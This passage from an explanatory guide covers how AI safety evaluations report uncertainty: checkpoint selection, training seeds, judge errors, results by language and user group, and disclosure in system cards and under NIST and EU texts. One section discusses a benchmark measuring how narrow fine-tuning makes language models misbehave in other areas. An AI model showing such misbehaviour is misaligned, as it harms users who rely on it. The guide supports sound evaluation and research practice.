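8. What the evaluators didn't vary, such as the judge. The error bar leaves these choices out.

A system card with fifty tests of one model can give the version, how it was selected and the number of training runs once, and leave the rest to the individual entries. For a claim about a released model, "one training run" is a sufficient answer to the fourth item, and readers can tell from it that they shouldn't extend the result to the next model.

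### One sentence rewritten

This is how the 3.2% could look as a full entry. The model and all the numbers are invented.

> Example Assistant 2 gave unsafe answers to 32 of 1,000 harmful requests, a failure rate of 3.2% (95% Wilson interval 2.3% to 4.5%). This result applies to the released weights, saved at step 8,000, without the external filters that also protect users. The developer chose this checkpoint from six by testing them on 500 other requests, and ran this test only afterward. All six come from one training run, so the result doesn't describe the training recipe or a successor model. Contractors wrote the requests separately in each language, and the model answered each request once at temperature 1. A second pass with new sampling seeds gave 29 failures. The interval accounts for the choice of requests and the sampling of answers, but not for errors by the judge, because the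 evaluators used the same judge throughout. Two people checked all 32 flagged answers and 200 of the others. They rejected 4 flags and found 1 missed failure.

| Language | Requests | Failures | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 1.3% to 3.5% |
| Spanish | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| Swahili | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| All, as tested | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

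Readers can work out more from this entry than from the original sentence. The 3.2% depends on the test's mix of languages. If 90% of real harmful requests are in English, 9% in Spanish and 1% in Swahili, the weighted failure rate is 2.4%. The rate in Swahili is about four times the rate in English, but the contractors didn't translate one set of requests into the other languages, so the Swahili requests may simply have been harder.

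The check of the judge matters more than the interval. At face value, the two corrections nearly cancel. Removing 4 false alarms leaves 28 failures, and 1 miss in 200 suggests about 5 more among the 968 unflagged answers, for a rate of 3.3%. But 1 miss in 200 is also compatible with a miss rate of about 2.8%, which would add about 27 failures to the 28 and raise the failure rate to 5.5%, well above the upper end of the printed interval. The evaluators should check more unflagged answers before they collect more prompts.

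### What published reports disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests whose lead author is McCaslin. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19 criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

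Every report missed the same seven criteria, including a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of which results would have overturned the conclusion. Google DeepMind's report gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, while the other two reports did not give them for the same test. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other developers were probably disclosing less. The comparison is more than a year old, and developers may have changed their practice since.

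One of their cases shows why an entry should specify the test's format. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one answer per question. When the test's makers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

STREAM includes questions about the exact model version, the uncertainty and the number of evaluation runs. It has none about how the developer chose the version, whether other training runs exist, or how results differ between user groups. A report could therefore meet every criterion and still lack three of the eight items above. Developers sometimes have security reasons to withhold details of a biological test. In those cases, Reed and colleagues accepted confirmation from a third party instead.

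It is also often unclear whether the tested version was the released one. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published an index of eight developers' safety practices. Its entries on biological and chemical risk state that the final tests used the released version for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and apparently Z.ai. They contain no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, so readers can't tell whether those four tested the released version.

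OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores for earlier models using the latest versions of those models, so the scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Anyone who compares a model's scores across several system cards may therefore be comparing different weights. The card also discloses that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 Instant's cyber capability from tests at a very high reasoning effort, although the product runs at a low one.

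In the same card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, in six of eight categories of disallowed content. An asterisk marks the two declines that are significant on an exact McNemar test, the exact sign test described earlier. OpenAI calls the model "comparable" in the other categories but doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test could have missed.

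Readers can work out the probable size of the extremism test from its scores. Four successive models scored 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943. If each answered every prompt once, the smallest test that fits these scores has 53 prompts, with 0, 1, 0 and 3 failures. The fourth model then has three new failures and no improvements compared with the third, which gives a p-value of 0.25 and explains why its score has no asterisk for significance. The next size that fits is 105 prompts, but the fourth model would then have six new failures and a p-value of 0.03, which would normally get an asterisk. The test therefore probably has 53 prompts. At that size, even five new failures, or a drop of 9.4 points, would not have got an asterisk.

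OpenAI's gender bias measure rose from 0.0072 to 0.0101. OpenAI reports no statistically meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlap, but it doesn't print the intervals. Overlap is a poor test of significance. If two independent results have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the results are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8 standard errors.

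### What official texts ask for

In the United States, the main text on reporting is voluntary and, as far as its public status shows, unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft. An evaluator who claims to follow NIST AI 800-2 should therefore specify the version. (NIST AI 800-3, the source of the mixed models described earlier, is a separate, published report on statistical methods.)

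The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers how to analyze uncertainty, share data and word claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes or describes many of its recommendations. The two sources of variation the draft identifies are the sampling of answers and the choice of test items, not retraining. It cautions that the statistics may not account for other sources, such as the prompt format.

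The draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items. With a 0 or 1 for each prompt and model, readers of safety reports could calculate paired differences or run the split-half test themselves. If the prompts are sensitive, evaluators can number them instead of publishing their text, and label which ones share a request.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further and make repeated testing a basic requirement. They tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They ask for the variance of each task's results across runs, and for worst outcomes as well as averages. Their "runs" are repeated tests of one finished model, so a developer could follow all of this advice without learning how much results would vary if the model were trained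 again.

The International Network's guidance is also voluntary, and it covers automated capability tests. It explicitly excludes refusal tests and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most failure rates fall outside its scope, but its advice on record-keeping still suits them. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the settings, the test code version and the company that hosts the model, because hosts may run the same weights in a compressed form that behaves differently. It also advises them to keep the items for the final result separate from those used for tuning, typically 20–30% of the total.

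In July 2026, NIST also released broader draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, with input due by 16 September.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's Safety and Security chapter to meet the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also show compliance by other means. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the overview's timetable allowed the Commission to begin enforcement a year later, with requests for information, access to models or recalls. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories and the EU AI Office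 discussed how to put specific measures into practice on 17 July 2026.

Appendix 3 of the code requires signatories' tests to have internal validity (the result is sound on its own terms), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that testers have to match the model's expected context of use. Signatories also have to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. These evaluators need access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

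If an outside test used such a version, its entry should state clearly that users get a different one. Reproducibility is a property of the evaluation, and another team can reproduce a test on the same weights. None of the provisions described here calls for a developer to train a second model with a new seed. Whether readers learn about variation between training runs depends mostly on what the evaluators choose to disclose.

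### A limit disclosed well

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a good disclosure of this kind in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures how much fine-tuning on a narrow task increases eight kinds of misbehaviour outside that task. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using one seed for each of the 104 combinations. Their 95% intervals come from resampling the test items, and they write that "these intervals do not capture variation across training seeds". They repeat this next to the ranking, where it matters most, and explain in the limitations that running several seeds for all 104 combinations would have taken much more computing power.

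With this, readers can judge which parts of the ranking to trust. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, scored 0.565 and the second 0.306, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The third and fourth scored 0.236 and 0.220, and their intervals don't overlap. Suppose that a new seed typically moved the result of a single fine-tuning run by 0.05. Each model's score averages 13 such runs, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.02 from the seeds alone. The gap between third and fourth place would then be less than one standard error, while the gap between first and second would be about 13. Running a few extra seeds for the models in the middle would take little compute and would help show whether their order holds.

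Domingues and colleagues overstate the benefit of training each misaligned model and its harmless control with the same seed. They conclude that training randomness can't explain a difference between the two, but a shared seed cancels only random effects that are the same for both models, and the same random choices can have different effects on different data. The controls showed almost no misbehaviour, so the large differences can be trusted, but small ones still need to be checked with more seeds.

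### Signs of trouble

Readers can often work out how an unexplained error bar was calculated. Suppose a report gives "5% ± 0.5" for 400 prompts. With one answer per prompt, a 95% interval would be about ± 2.1 points and a single standard error about 1.1, so neither fits. But if the model answered each prompt 20 times and someone treated all 8,000 answers as independent, the 95% interval would be ± 0.5. That error bar is probably much too narrow for a claim about other prompts. The word "runs" is also worth checking, because "averaged over five runs" can mean five trained models or five tests of the same one.

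The claim "our method reduces unsafe answers" is about a training recipe. If the paper used only one seed, the reader can still accept that one trained model did better than another. Judging whether the method caused the difference requires comparing the gap with the spread between seeds in similar studies. When the gap is two or three points, it is usually unknown whether the method caused it.

When a report uses phrases such as "best checkpoint" or "peak performance", the reader should check whether it includes a fresh test. If it doesn't, the reader can roughly estimate the possible selection effect from the number of checkpoints and prompts. Even this estimate is impossible if the report doesn't disclose how many checkpoints the developer compared.

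Group results without counts are hardest to interpret when they look perfect. "No failures among users over 65" could be based on 3,000 conversations or on 30, and 30 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Readers should be equally suspicious of missing groups. If a developer supports forty languages but reports results for six, the reader should ask how the developer chose those six.
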